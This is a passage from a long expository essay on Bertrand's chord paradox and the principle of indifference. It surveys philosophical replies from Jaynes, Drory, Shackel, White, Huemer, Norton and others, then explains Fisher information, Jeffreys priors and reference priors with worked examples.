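Drory uses a spinner to derive the answer 1/3. The experimenter spins a needle at the centre of the circle, walks in the direction it points as far as the circumference, spins again, and draws a line through that spot in the direction of the second spin. This procedure involves only angles, which don't depend on the circle's size, and it requires the circle to be in place already. Rescaling and shifting therefore put no further constraints on the probabilities. Drory gets the answer from rotation alone, by requiring that the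 probabilities stay the same if we measure the two spins from two independently chosen directions.

The claim that these are the same symmetries is weaker for the spinner than for the darts. Symmetry under rotation of the whole circle does not alone determine how the second spin is distributed relative to the first. We must also assume that the second spin is fair, which is reasonable for a spinner, but Bertrand's question doesn't include one. This supports Drory's main point that the physical procedure determines which mathematical conditions count as symmetries.

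Drory ran an experiment in which a falling stick makes the chord directly, because a defender of Jaynes could object that darts and spinners only pick out points and leave the experimenter to draw the chord, whereas a thrown straw is itself a line. He balanced a thin pointed stick upright on a chosen point of the circumference and let it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were longer than the triangle's side. He had derived a probability of 33.3% from symmetry. With a probability of 1/2, he should have seen about 180 long chords.

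Both experiments matched their predictions. They do not conflict, because Jaynes tested straws thrown from a distance and Drory tested sticks falling from the edge of the circle. Drory still finds Jaynes's method useful when the procedure is already known. Someone throwing straws does not pick midpoints directly, so it is hard to see which quantity should be uniform, but the symmetry of the throw determines it.

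### One question or several

Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), sorts the attempts to resolve the paradox into two strategies. The Distinction strategy, whose main defender is Louis Marinoff, treats Bertrand's question as several questions with the same wording. Each has its own answer, so there is no contradiction. The Well-posing strategy treats it as a single question and adds whatever it lacks, as Jaynes did with his symmetries.

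Shackel rejects both. The principle of indifference is supposed to be enough to assign rational probabilities, even for someone who knows only that there is a circle and a chord. Telling this person that the answer is 1/3 for one method and 1/2 for another doesn't give them a probability. Van Fraassen had similarly argued that if someone has to tell us which quantity to make uniform, we no longer need a principle of indifference. Shackel objects that Jaynes, by choosing a specific physical procedure, solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's.

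One could apply indifference to the methods themselves, which Shackel calls metaindifference. If we give Bertrand's three methods equal probability, the chance of a long chord is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 13/36. But if we count Drory's spinner and his falling stick as separate methods, there are four methods and the chance becomes 17/48. There are infinitely many other methods, and Shackel argues that no probability distribution over all of them counts as *the* uniform one. If so, choosing a distribution over methods raises the same paradox, and applying indifference to those distributions would only repeat it.

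Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, think they can avoid this regress. They divide the paradox into an "easy" problem of specifying what kind of object is being randomised and a "hard" problem of specifying what "at random" means for that object. They solve the hard problem by averaging over every possible way of tossing the object, using the cells of equal size described earlier. The average probability is 1/2 for a stick, 1/3 for two pebbles that land on the circumference, and 1/4 for one pebble that marks the midpoint. They see no paradox in these results, because they come from different questions about different objects.

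According to Sassoli de Bianchi's reply, Shackel has since objected that the average depends on how we label the chords. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi describe a stick by its direction and its distance across the circle, and make their cells equal in those quantities. We could also describe it by the two points where it crosses the circumference, and cells of equal size in those terms would give 1/3. As with the cubes, Sassoli de Bianchi looks to the physical object for the right notion of size, so the answer depends mostly on how we solve the "easy" problem.

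Gyenis and Rédei (2012), in *Defusing Bertrand's Paradox*, deny that there is a contradiction to resolve. They define "labelling invariance" as the requirement that renaming the outcomes should turn one uniform distribution into another, and they take Bertrand's paradox to prove that this requirement fails. Renaming the chords does not change any chord's probability, provided we carry the probabilities over to the new names. A conflict arises only if we discard the original probabilities and spread probability evenly over the new names. This defence frees the principle of indifference from inconsistency, but Gyenis and Rédei accept a limit on what it can do, arguing that no version of the principle can guarantee accurate descriptions or successful predictions.

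Some Bayesians have proposed replacing indifference with the maximum entropy principle, under which we choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, conclude that it works no better than indifference for the chord problem. If all we know about a quantity is its range, the maximum entropy distribution is usually uniform on whatever scale we used to measure entropy.

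### Knowing a symmetry and not knowing the procedure

Jaynes's method gives a definite answer when we know enough about how the chord is produced. If someone is tossing long straws from across a room, the right probability is 1/2, and we can work that out without tossing any. Jaynes compared this with dealing cards. We can calculate the probabilities of poker hands without recording thousands of them, and if the hands didn't turn up at the expected rates, we would conclude that the dealer was shuffling badly. In both cases we have evidence that certain differences, such as where the circle is or how the deck was arranged, don't affect the probabilities.

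A person who has no idea how the chord was chosen lacks this evidence. Their not knowing where the circle is doesn't show that the procedure ignores its position, and Drory's spinner is a procedure that depends on it. The two people would also learn differently from the same results. Suppose the first five chords are all long. Someone who is certain that the chords come from blindly thrown straws still gives the sixth a 50% chance of being long. Someone who began by dividing their belief equally among Bertrand's three methods would raise that chance from 36% to 47% by Bayes' rule, because five long chords in a row are strong evidence for random distances over the other two methods.

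Jaynes thought his method had limits, and gave von Mises's mixture of wine and water as an example. He saw no unambiguous way to apply his symmetries to it, and suggested that such a problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the invariances.

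## Whether one description of the possibilities is privileged

Jaynes's symmetries determine the chance of a long chord only for someone who knows something about how chords come about. Anyone else who wants to use the principle of indifference needs a different reason to spread probability evenly over one quantity instead of another. Philosophers have proposed several reasons, and some have concluded that there are none. The problem is easiest to see as three premises about the factory whose cubes have sides of up to 2 cm:

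1. Balance: our evidence is evenly balanced between equal intervals of side, and also between equal intervals of volume.
2. Equal probability: if our evidence is evenly balanced between two propositions, we should give them equal probabilities.
3. Equivalence: if we know that two propositions are equivalent, they have the same probability.

The possible side lengths divide into two 1 cm intervals, so by Balance and Equal probability, the probability that the side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. The possible volumes divide into eight 1 cm³ intervals, so by the same premises, the probability that the volume is at most 1 cm³ is 1/8. But the cubes with sides of at most 1 cm are the cubes with volumes of at most 1 cm³, so by Equivalence the two probabilities should be equal. At least one premise must be false. Equal probability is the principle of indifference itself, so anyone who wants to keep it unchanged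 has to reject Balance or Equivalence.

Hardly anyone rejects Equivalence. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a draft defence of the classical theory of probability, comes closest by arguing that the side and area descriptions belong to different factories. In each imagined factory, a dial sets the size of the next cube. Cubes with sides of at most 1 cm take up half the dial if its markings are evenly spaced by side length, but a quarter if they are evenly spaced by face area. Van Fraassen had objected that nobody needs the principle once they know which quantity to make uniform. The draft reasonably replies that a dial is only machinery, and we still need the principle to get from its markings to a probability. But someone who knows nothing about the factory doesn't know what its dial measures, so they still have to choose between side and area.

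A reply can rescue the principle without telling anyone which probabilities to assign, so each reply should be tested on two cases. The first is the cube factory when we know nothing about how it works. The second, from Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), is a mixture in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, as does the ratio of wine to water. The chance of more water than wine is 2/3 if the water-to-wine ratio is uniform, but 1/3 if the wine-to-water ratio is uniform. A cube's side length and volume differ mathematically, so there might be some reason to prefer one of them. With the mixture, however, swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other, so any feature of one is also a feature of the other, and neither ratio causes or explains the other.

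### Whether the evidence is balanced

Roger White rejects Balance in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). He imagines a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. Suppose our evidence is balanced between a side of 0 to 1 inch and a side of 1 to 2 inches, and also between an area of 0 to 1 square inch and an area of 1 to 2 square inches. A plate with a side of 0 to 1 inch has an area of 0 to 1 square inch, and vice versa, so the evidence should also be balanced between a side of 1 to 2 inches and an area of 1 to 2 square inches. But a side of 1 to 2 inches allows any area from 1 to 4 square inches. The evidence can't be balanced, because we surely have more reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 4 square inches than that it is between 1 and 2.

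White's argument makes two assumptions. The first is that if the evidence is balanced between one claim and a second, and between the second and a third, then it is balanced between the first and the third. The second is that a broader claim has more support than a narrower one it includes, provided the extra possibilities are still open. Given these assumptions, the two judgements of balance conflict without any use of probabilities or the principle of indifference. White concludes that the factory example refutes the judgements and is no objection to the principle.

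The principle that survives is fairly weak. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes two rules. Keynes and White accept the weaker one, which requires equal confidence in propositions when the evidence is symmetric between them. Richard Pettigrew defends a stronger one, which counts all the possibilities a person recognises as symmetric whenever there is no evidence. Someone who accepts only the weaker rule still has to work out when evidence is symmetric. White's argument proves that at least one of two natural judgements about the plates is wrong, but not which one, so it gives no probability for the plates or the cubes.

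The weak rule does better with Norton's mixture. If nothing we know distinguishes wine from water, we have as much reason to expect more wine as more water, and each gets a probability of 1/2. Norton points out that infinitely many densities have this symmetry, and that the uniform density does not. All the symmetric densities put half the probability on water-to-wine ratios between 1 and 2, but they can put any part of that half between 1 and 1.5, so the symmetry leaves most other probabilities about the mixture open.

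Novack (2010), in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, calls White's defence a "Pyrrhic victory". If Balance is false, our evidence must favour one range of side lengths or areas over another, although we know nothing about the factory except the largest size it makes. We could avoid this by following Keynes, who thought that some probabilities cannot be compared. Evidence might then favour neither of two claims without being balanced between them. But then the principle doesn't apply to the cubes.

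### Quantities that explain other quantities

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes to settle which judgement of balance is right by assigning equal probabilities at the most basic level of explanation. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The draw determines the state of the lamp, so Huemer gives each colour a probability of 1/3. The lamp then has a 1/3 chance of being on, rather than the 1/2 we would get by treating its two states as equally likely.

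The rule also applies to some pairs of reciprocally related quantities. Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 mph. The chance that the trip took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if its duration is uniform and 2/3 if her speed is uniform. Huemer chooses 2/3 because Sue's speed explains how long she took. He thinks the choice depends on which quantity determines the other in the world, even if we define speed in terms of time.

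We need to know quite a lot to find the most basic level. Sue's speed depends in turn on the power her engine delivered, and the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed. If air resistance were the only thing slowing the car, a uniform distribution over power would raise the chance from 67% to 80%. Huemer suggests using the most basic level we are aware of. He accepts that when we discover a deeper one, we may have to revise our probabilities by some method other than Bayes' rule.

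For cubes, the probability that the side is at most 1 cm depends on how the cubes are made. If the factory saws each cube to a chosen length, Huemer's rule makes the side uniform and the probability is 1/2. If it casts each cube from a measured amount of molten iron, the volume explains the side, so the volume is uniform and the probability is 1/8. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how the rule applies when we don't know the process. He reports that in a similar case, where emotions might cause political beliefs, beliefs might cause emotions, or there might be no causal link, Huemer gives each theory a probability of 1/3. If sawing and casting were the only possible processes, the same approach would give (1/2 + 1/8)/2, or 31%, for the cubes. But if we counted two kinds of sawing as separate processes, it would give 37.5%. Shackel's objection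 to averaging over ways of choosing a chord applies here too.

Smithson objects more generally that the possibilities on a single level of explanation can be divided up in several ways. Huemer wants his rule to justify learning from experience. Suppose a process has an unknown but fixed chance of producing outcome A. That chance explains the sequence of outcomes, so Huemer gives it a uniform prior, and after 98 As in a row the next outcome has a 99% chance of being A. Smithson adds the hypothesis that the chance was fixed until now but is zero from now on. This fits the 98 outcomes as well as the hypothesis that the chance stays fixed, so the run of As gives no reason to prefer either. If the two hypotheses start with equal probabilities, the chance of another A is only about 1/2, however long the run. Most people would find Smithson's hypothesis far-fetched, but Huemer's rule doesn't exclude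 it, because both hypotheses are about the same kind of law.

We can use Huemer's rule when we know which quantity explains the other. When neither does, he accepts that the probability may be indeterminate, or that we may need some further principle. For example, neither of the two ratios in Norton's mixture explains the other.

### Amounts of liquid and simple hypotheses

In *Dissolving the Wine/Water Paradox* (2004), Jeffrey Mikkelson proposed applying the principle of indifference to the amounts of wine and water, which determine both ratios. In a glass that holds a fixed total, the amount of wine is the total minus the amount of water. Because this relationship is linear, a distribution that is uniform over one amount is also uniform over the other. If both ratios lie between 1/3 and 3, the chance of at most twice as much wine as water is 5/6, the same answer that wine's share of the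 mixture gave earlier.

This answer depends on the total being fixed. Suppose someone adds between 1/3 of a litre and 3 litres of wine to a litre of water. If the amount of wine is uniformly distributed, the chance is 5/8. Suppose instead that they pour up to a litre of each liquid, with the two amounts independent and uniformly distributed, and discard any mixture outside the permitted range. The chance is then 7/8, although this method also treats wine and water alike. We can therefore use Mikkelson's solution if we know how someone filled the glass, but not if we know only the limits on the ratio. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, adds several more solutions to Mikkelson's and argues that a probability means nothing apart from the set of possibilities it belongs to.

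Schwarz looks to simplicity for a privileged description, and proposes giving equal prior probabilities to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific. He draws on Solomonoff's theory of induction, which treats a hypothesis as a program that generates data and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest such program. A preference for simplicity leads to a kind of indifference. If every hypothesis is more probable than any hypothesis one step more complex, hypotheses of equal complexity must have similar probabilities, because they are all less probable than the hypotheses one step simpler and more probable than those one step more complex.

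The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and any theory can be very short in a contrived language. Schwarz thinks there must be a privileged language but doesn't know how to define it, and he says it is "completely unclear" what his principle implies for the cube factory. Simplicity also seems unable to decide between a quantity and its reciprocal, since a program that prints a number needs only a short extra instruction to print its reciprocal. So Schwarz gives a reason to think some rule exists, but he doesn't supply one we can apply to either test case.

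### Giving up equal probability

Van Fraassen rejects the principle of indifference altogether, but he accepts a deeper symmetry requirement, that problems which are essentially the same must have the same solution. He argues in *Indifference* that the principle violates this requirement, because restating the cube problem in terms of volume changes the answer even though the problem is essentially the same.

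He also doubts that we could use even an unambiguous principle to predict how often things will happen. One of its best-known successes is Buffon's needle, in which someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are both uniform and independent, the chance that the needle crosses a line is 1/π, or about 32%, which matches experiments. But if we replace the angle with the distance the needle extends at right angles to the lines, and assume that this distance is uniform, the chance is 25%.

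We can justify a uniform prior over the angle by arguing that turning the floor should make no difference. A distribution that is uniform in the angle stays uniform when the floor turns, unlike one that is uniform in the distance. Van Fraassen replies that such symmetries may not hold in the physical situation, so a correct prediction depends on nature happening to fit the assumptions. On his view, logic alone doesn't determine a probability for the cubes or the mixture.

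Schwarz objects that if we abandon the principle, we cannot criticise some obviously unreasonable beliefs. Suppose only a gardener, a butler or a cook could have committed a murder, and we have no further evidence. Someone who feels sure that the gardener did it seems to be making a mistake, and Schwarz asks which rule they have broken if not the principle of indifference. A defender of van Fraassen could answer that we know a lot about gardeners, butlers and cooks, and that none of it makes one of them more likely to be the murderer. But this only shows that our evidence is balanced. To criticise the person who is sure about the gardener, we still need the premise that balanced evidence requires equal or roughly equal probabilities.

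### Equal support without probabilities

Norton agrees that evenly balanced evidence calls for equal belief, and thinks this is close to a platitude. He rejects the assumption that degrees of belief under complete ignorance are probabilities, which add up. In Keynes's example, a man may live in France, Ireland or Great Britain, and under complete ignorance the three countries have equal support. If we list only France and the British Isles, these also have equal support. France is on both lists, so the British Isles must have as much support as Ireland alone. Probabilities allow this only if Great Britain has a probability of zero. Norton concludes that, under complete ignorance, every claim that could be either true or false has the same degree of belief, however broad or narrow it is. If so, White's argument fails, because a broader claim need not have more support than a narrower one.

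Jaynes had hoped to find the right probabilities by looking for symmetries, but Norton argues that too much ignorance produces too many symmetries. Suppose we know only that *x* is between 0 and 1. We could just as well use 1 − *x*, and applying the same formula again gives back *x*, so we have no reason to treat either quantity as the original. The same is true of 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²). If our prior must be the same on all three scales, the chance that *x* is below 0.2 has to equal both the chance that it is above 0.8 and the chance that it is above 0.4. That leaves no probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument with other numbers in place of 0.2 shows that there is no probability anywhere. Someone who is completely ignorant about *x* has no grounds for excluding 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), even though nobody would measure anything that way in practice.

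Norton's approach removes the contradiction in both test cases, but it has serious drawbacks. A side under 1 mm gets the same degree of belief as a side under 1.99 cm, and we can't calculate an average size. Norton accepts that degrees of belief in his state of ignorance don't add, and that we can't start from that state and apply Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. He still allows equal probabilities when we know enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities, as we do with a die. He is also dissatisfied with the common alternative of representing ignorance by a set of probability distributions.

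Like Norton, Novack keeps Balance and gives up the requirement that beliefs behave like probabilities. In his version of the principle, if we have no more reason to believe either of two claims than the other, we shouldn't lean towards either. He rejects White's assumption that balance carries over from one pair of claims to the next, using an example he credits to Fitelson. Police show a witness a long row of colour swatches and ask which matches a getaway car. Neighbouring swatches look identical, so the witness has no more reason to choose one than the next, but can easily choose between the first and the thousandth. This is a real counterexample, but it depends on many tiny differences, whereas the square plates involve only a few large ones.

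Novack recognises this difference and offers another case. A man is thinking of two claims that can't both be true but could both be false, and he refuses to say what they are. Novack thinks we may reasonably lean neither towards the first claim nor towards its denial, and likewise with the second. Probabilities don't permit this, because each claim would get 1/2, leaving no chance that both were false. Someone who thinks beliefs should be probabilities can reply that, once we know the claims exclude each other, we have a reason to think each is less likely than its denial. Novack concedes that disputes over such cases may rest on conflicting intuitions.

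Novack aims only to show that the cube factory example doesn't refute the principle, and a rule against favouring one possibility over another can be correct without giving a numerical probability. But suppose someone offers to pay us £10 if the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm, and asks how much we would pay for the offer. We can't work out a price from Norton's single degree of ignorance or from Novack's rule.

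## Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Statisticians who use Bayes' rule need a prior before they can analyse data, so they can't settle for a principle that gives no numbers. In 1946 the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys published a recipe for calculating a prior. It gives the same probabilities whether we apply it to sides, volumes or any other scale, whereas a flat density does not, as the cube factory shows. Jeffreys's recipe can do this because it uses how the data we plan to collect depend on the unknown quantity, which the principle of indifference ignores.

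### Fisher information and Jeffreys's rule

Suppose a model gives the probability *p*(*x* | *θ*) of each possible set of data *x* for each value of an unknown *θ*. If a small change in *θ* would change these probabilities a lot, the data will help us tell neighbouring values of *θ* apart. Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how well they do so. For each possible *x*, we find how steeply the logarithm of its probability rises or falls as *θ* changes, and square that slope. The Fisher information is the average of these squares when *θ* is the true value:

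$$I(\theta)=\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln p(x\mid\theta)\right)^2$$

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

Take one toss of a bent coin that lands heads with unknown probability *p*. The logarithm of the probability of heads is ln *p*, which has slope 1/*p*. For tails it is ln(1 − *p*), which has slope −1/(1 − *p*). The average squared slope is

$$I(p)=p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

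Information from independent tosses adds up, so *n* tosses give information of *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The typical error in estimating *p* is roughly one divided by the square root of this. With 100 tosses, the typical error is 5 percentage points if *p* is 50%, but only 1 point if *p* is 1%.

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

$$p(\theta)\propto\sqrt{I(\theta)}$$

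The density is therefore higher where the data would give a more precise estimate. For the coin, it is about five times as high at 1% as at 50%. As Abbott and Machta explain in *Far from Asymptopia* (2022), Fisher information defines a kind of distance, and a stretch of length *L* contains about *L* values that can be distinguished using the data. Jeffreys's prior is uniform over this distance.

To see why the scale doesn't matter, let *φ* be another description of the same unknown, such as the odds instead of the probability. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope with respect to *φ* is the slope with respect to *θ* multiplied by *dθ*/*dφ*. Squaring and averaging gives

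$$I(\varphi)=I(\theta)\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{I(\varphi)}=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

The second equation is the change-of-variables formula, so applying the rule directly to *φ* gives the same density as applying it to *θ* and converting the result. Jeffreys's rule is not the only one with this property, as Mana (2016) notes in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*. The proof therefore removes an objection to the rule but does not show that we must adopt it.

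### Priors for chances, errors and rates

For the coin, the rule gives a density of 1/(π√(*p*(1 − *p*))), which is lowest at 1/2 and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. The chance that *p* is at most 10% is 20%, twice what a uniform distribution over *p* would give. We can check the claim about scales by starting again with the odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The Fisher information about the odds is *n*/(*o*(1 + *o*)²), so the density is 1/(π(1 + *o*)√*o*). A probability of 10% means odds of 1/9, and the chance that the odds are at most 1/9 is again 20%.

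The same steps give priors for other common kinds of data. Each prior is uniform over the function of the unknown shown in the last column.

| Data | Unknown | Fisher information | Prior proportional to | Uniform over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in *n* trials | Chance of success, *p* | *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | arcsin √*p* |
| *n* measurements with normal errors of known size | Mean, *μ* | *n*/*σ*² | a constant | *μ* |
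| *n* measurements with a known mean | Standard deviation, *σ* | 2*n*/*σ*² | 1/*σ* | ln *σ* |
| Number of events in a fixed period *T* | Rate, *λ* | *T*/*λ* | 1/√*λ* | √*λ* |
| *n* waiting times between events | Rate, *λ* | *n*/*λ*² | 1/*λ* | ln *λ* |

Normal errors follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation *σ* is their typical size. If an instrument is equally precise everywhere, the data determine every value of the mean equally well, so the prior for the mean is flat. The prior for *σ* is log-uniform because the data determine *σ* to within the same percentage whatever its size. Treating the origin or the unit of a scale as arbitrary gives the same densities. All the priors in the table except the first are improper unless we add bounds.

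The last two rows are about the same unknown. Suppose a volcano erupts at random at a steady average rate. One geologist decides to watch it for 30 years and sees three eruptions. Another decides to watch until the third eruption, which comes after exactly 30 years. They have the same data but different Jeffreys priors. The first geologist therefore expects 3.5/30 eruptions a year, or about one every 8.6 years, and the second expects 3/30, or one every 10 years.

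### How the prior depends on the planned experiment

The geologists disagree because Fisher information is an average over all the data an experiment might produce, so it depends on the plan for the experiment. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give the total Fisher information for trials that continue until some stopping point as the information from one trial multiplied by the expected number of trials. Reaching *r* successes takes *r*/*p* trials on average, so the information is *r*/(*p*²(1 − *p*)) and the prior is proportional to 1/(*p*√(1 − *p*)). This prior puts more weight on small values of *p* than the prior for a fixed number of trials does, because a small *p* would mean a longer and more informative experiment.

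A standard example, used in *The Bayesian Way* (2025), has 3 successes in 12 trials. One doctor testing a treatment might plan to treat 12 patients, while another plans to stop at the third recovery, which comes with the twelfth patient. The probability of this result is 220*p*³(1 − *p*)⁹ under the first plan and 55*p*³(1 − *p*)⁹ under the second. The factors 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' rule, so the two doctors would draw the same conclusion if they had the same prior.

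The likelihood principle generalises this. It holds that two results are the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their probabilities depend on it in the same way, apart from a constant factor. Many Bayesians see obeying this principle as an advantage over conventional significance tests, which violate it. If we test the hypothesis that at least half of all patients recover, the first doctor gets a p-value of 0.073 and the second gets 0.033. The p-value here is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if exactly half recover. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the second doctor's result is significant, although the patients did equally well.

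Bayesians lose this advantage when they use Jeffreys priors. After the trial, the first doctor estimates the chance of recovery at 3.5/13, or 27%, and the second at 3/12.5, or 24%. The gap shrinks as data accumulate. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes two physicists who see 10 successes in 100 trials under the same two plans. With Jeffreys priors, their estimates would be 10.4% and 10.0%.

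The gap is much wider when there is little data. Suppose both doctors look at their results after five patients, none of whom has recovered. The first estimates the chance of recovery at 0.5/6, or 8%. The second has no estimate, because the prior 1/(*p*√(1 − *p*)) puts infinite weight near zero, and the posterior is improper until at least one patient recovers.

Statisticians disagree about whether this dependence is a fault. George Box and George Tiao accepted in 1973 that the two plans should lead to different conclusions, but James Berger and Robert Wolpert objected in 1984 that this violates the likelihood principle. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) supports Box and Tiao's position. It compares the probability assigned to a range, such as 90%, with how often the range contains the true value. The two matched much better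 when each experiment had its own Jeffreys prior than when the priors were swapped, and the article presents this as evidence against the likelihood principle.

That is a good reason to use the prior if we want a method that is right 90% of the time over many experiments, but a weaker reason to think the prior describes what anyone should believe. The second doctor doesn't learn anything about the treatment by deciding when to stop. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that a plan can carry information if the person who chose it already knew something about the unknown quantity. But someone who plans to wait for three recoveries presumably thinks recoveries are not extremely rare, whereas Jeffreys's rule makes very small chances of recovery *more* probable under this plan.

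De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* that a researcher can stop collecting data whenever she likes if her prior represents her beliefs, so that she would bet on it. Most researchers instead use default priors that they would not bet on. De Heide and Grünwald regard such priors as tools at least as much as beliefs, and want each one to come with instructions about which inferences it is good for.

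### Measuring or weighing the cubes

Jeffreys's rule gives a definite prior for the cube factory once we say how we will measure the cubes. Suppose an instrument reads a quantity *y* that depends on the side *s*, with a normal error of constant standard deviation *e*. The Fisher information about the side is (*dy*/*ds*)²/*e*², so the prior density over sides is proportional to |*dy*/*ds*|. By the change-of-variables formula, this prior is uniform over *y*.

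If we measure the side with callipers that are equally accurate at every size, the prior is uniform over the side, and the chance that the side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. If we weigh the cube on a scale with a constant error, the prior is uniform over weight and therefore over volume, and the chance is 1/8. The instrument's accuracy doesn't affect the prior as long as it is the same throughout the range. But if we use both instruments, their relative accuracy matters. If the callipers have an error of 1 mm and the scale has an error equal to the weight of 0.1 cm³ of iron, the chance is 18%.

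Many instruments have a constant percentage error instead. The prior is then log-uniform whether we measure or weigh, but it gives no answer for the original factory problem because that problem sets no minimum size.

Under Jeffreys's rule, two people who both plan to weigh the cube will agree, even if one thinks in sides and the other in volumes. But the prior still depends on a choice of scale, which is now determined by how the cube will be measured. If the earlier offer pays £10 when the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm, someone who knows nothing about the factory should pay up to £5 for it if they plan to measure the side with callipers, but only up to £1.25 if they plan to weigh the cube. Norton's mixture of wine and water has the same problem, because the answer depends on which of the two ratios the instrument measures with constant error.

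### Reference priors

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that lets the data teach us as much as possible. We can measure what we learn from data *x* by how far the posterior (the distribution after updating) has moved from the prior. The standard measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities and averages it over the posterior. Averaging again over all the data we might see gives the expected information:

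$$\int p(x)\int p(\theta\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta\,dx$$

A change of scale multiplies the posterior and prior densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The expected information is therefore the same on every scale, and so is the prior that maximises it.

For a single experiment, however, this prior can be absurd. Suppose we toss the bent coin once. With a uniform prior over *p*, we expect to learn 0.28 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With Jeffreys's prior, we expect to learn 0.44 bits. The maximum is one bit, which we get from a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to a coin that always lands tails. We would then learn the exact value of *p* from one toss, but nobody believes that a bent coin must always land the same way.

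Bernardo avoided this by imagining that we repeat the whole experiment endlessly. Berger, Bernardo and Sun make the idea precise in *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009). Roughly, a reference prior maximizes the information we expect to gain from the data as the number of repetitions goes to infinity. When there is one unknown and the model is smooth enough for the posterior to approach a bell curve, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior, so Bernardo's approach gives a second justification for it.

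Reference priors also cover cases where these conditions fail. Suppose buses leave at regular intervals of unknown length *θ*, and we arrive at random, so our wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *θ*. The longest possible wait depends on *θ*, which violates the smoothness conditions behind Jeffreys's rule. The reference prior is proportional to 1/*θ*.

As a safeguard, Berger and colleagues accept an improper prior only if a version with wide but finite bounds would give nearly the same results on average over the data. They show why this is needed with an example by Fraser, Monette and Ng. Someone picks a positive whole number *θ*. A machine then halves it (rounding down), doubles it, or doubles it and adds one, each with probability 1/3, and shows us the result *x*. Given *x*, there are three candidates for *θ*: 2*x*, 2*x* + 1, and half of *x* rounded down. A uniform prior over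 all positive whole numbers makes the three equally probable, so we should be 2/3 sure that *θ* is one of the two larger candidates. But *θ* is one of those two only when the machine has halved it, which happens 1/3 of the time. The uniform prior fails Berger and colleagues' test, while the prior 1/*θ* passes it and gives the two larger candidates a combined probability of about 1/3.

### Several unknowns at once

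Most models have more than one unknown, and Jeffreys's rule then uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This can give bad results even in simple cases, such as normally distributed measurements whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. Applying the rule to each unknown separately gives a prior of 1/*σ*, which is flat for the mean and log-uniform for the standard deviation. Applying it to both together gives 1/*σ*² instead.

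Two measurements are enough to show that 1/*σ*² is worse. Each is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, so the true mean lies between them half the time. The prior 1/*σ* gives this same probability of exactly 1/2, whatever the values of the measurements, while 1/*σ*² gives 71%. Anyone who used Jeffreys's general rule would be systematically overconfident, as though they had an extra measurement.

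Reference priors avoid this by ordering the unknowns by importance. We first treat the quantity of interest as fixed and find a reference prior for the other unknown. We then use this prior to average the other unknown out of the model, and find a reference prior for the quantity of interest in the resulting model. For the mean and standard deviation, both orders give 1/*σ*.

The order usually matters, though, and so does the choice of quantity. An investor might care about the ratio *μ*/*σ*, which compares an investment's average return with its volatility. If we write *ρ* for this ratio, the prior 1/*σ* becomes a constant when we express it in terms of *ρ* and *σ*. But Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, report that the reference prior for someone interested in the ratio is proportional to

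$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}}$$

which gives less weight to large ratios. Two investors with the same information should therefore start with different distributions for the same pair of numbers if one asks about the average return and the other about the ratio. As with the doctors, this makes sense for a tool that should have a known error rate for a particular question. It is hard to understand as a description of what the investors believe about the investment.

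The problem gets worse as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose a laboratory measures thousands of unrelated quantities once each, with a standard error of 1. Jeffreys's prior is flat over each quantity, which is sensible for estimating any one of them but not for estimating the average of their squares. If every true value is zero, this average is zero, yet the posterior puts almost all its probability close to 2. A distribution that is flat over each of many quantities is far from flat over the sum of their squares, for the same reason that a distribution uniform over the side of a cube is not uniform over its volume.

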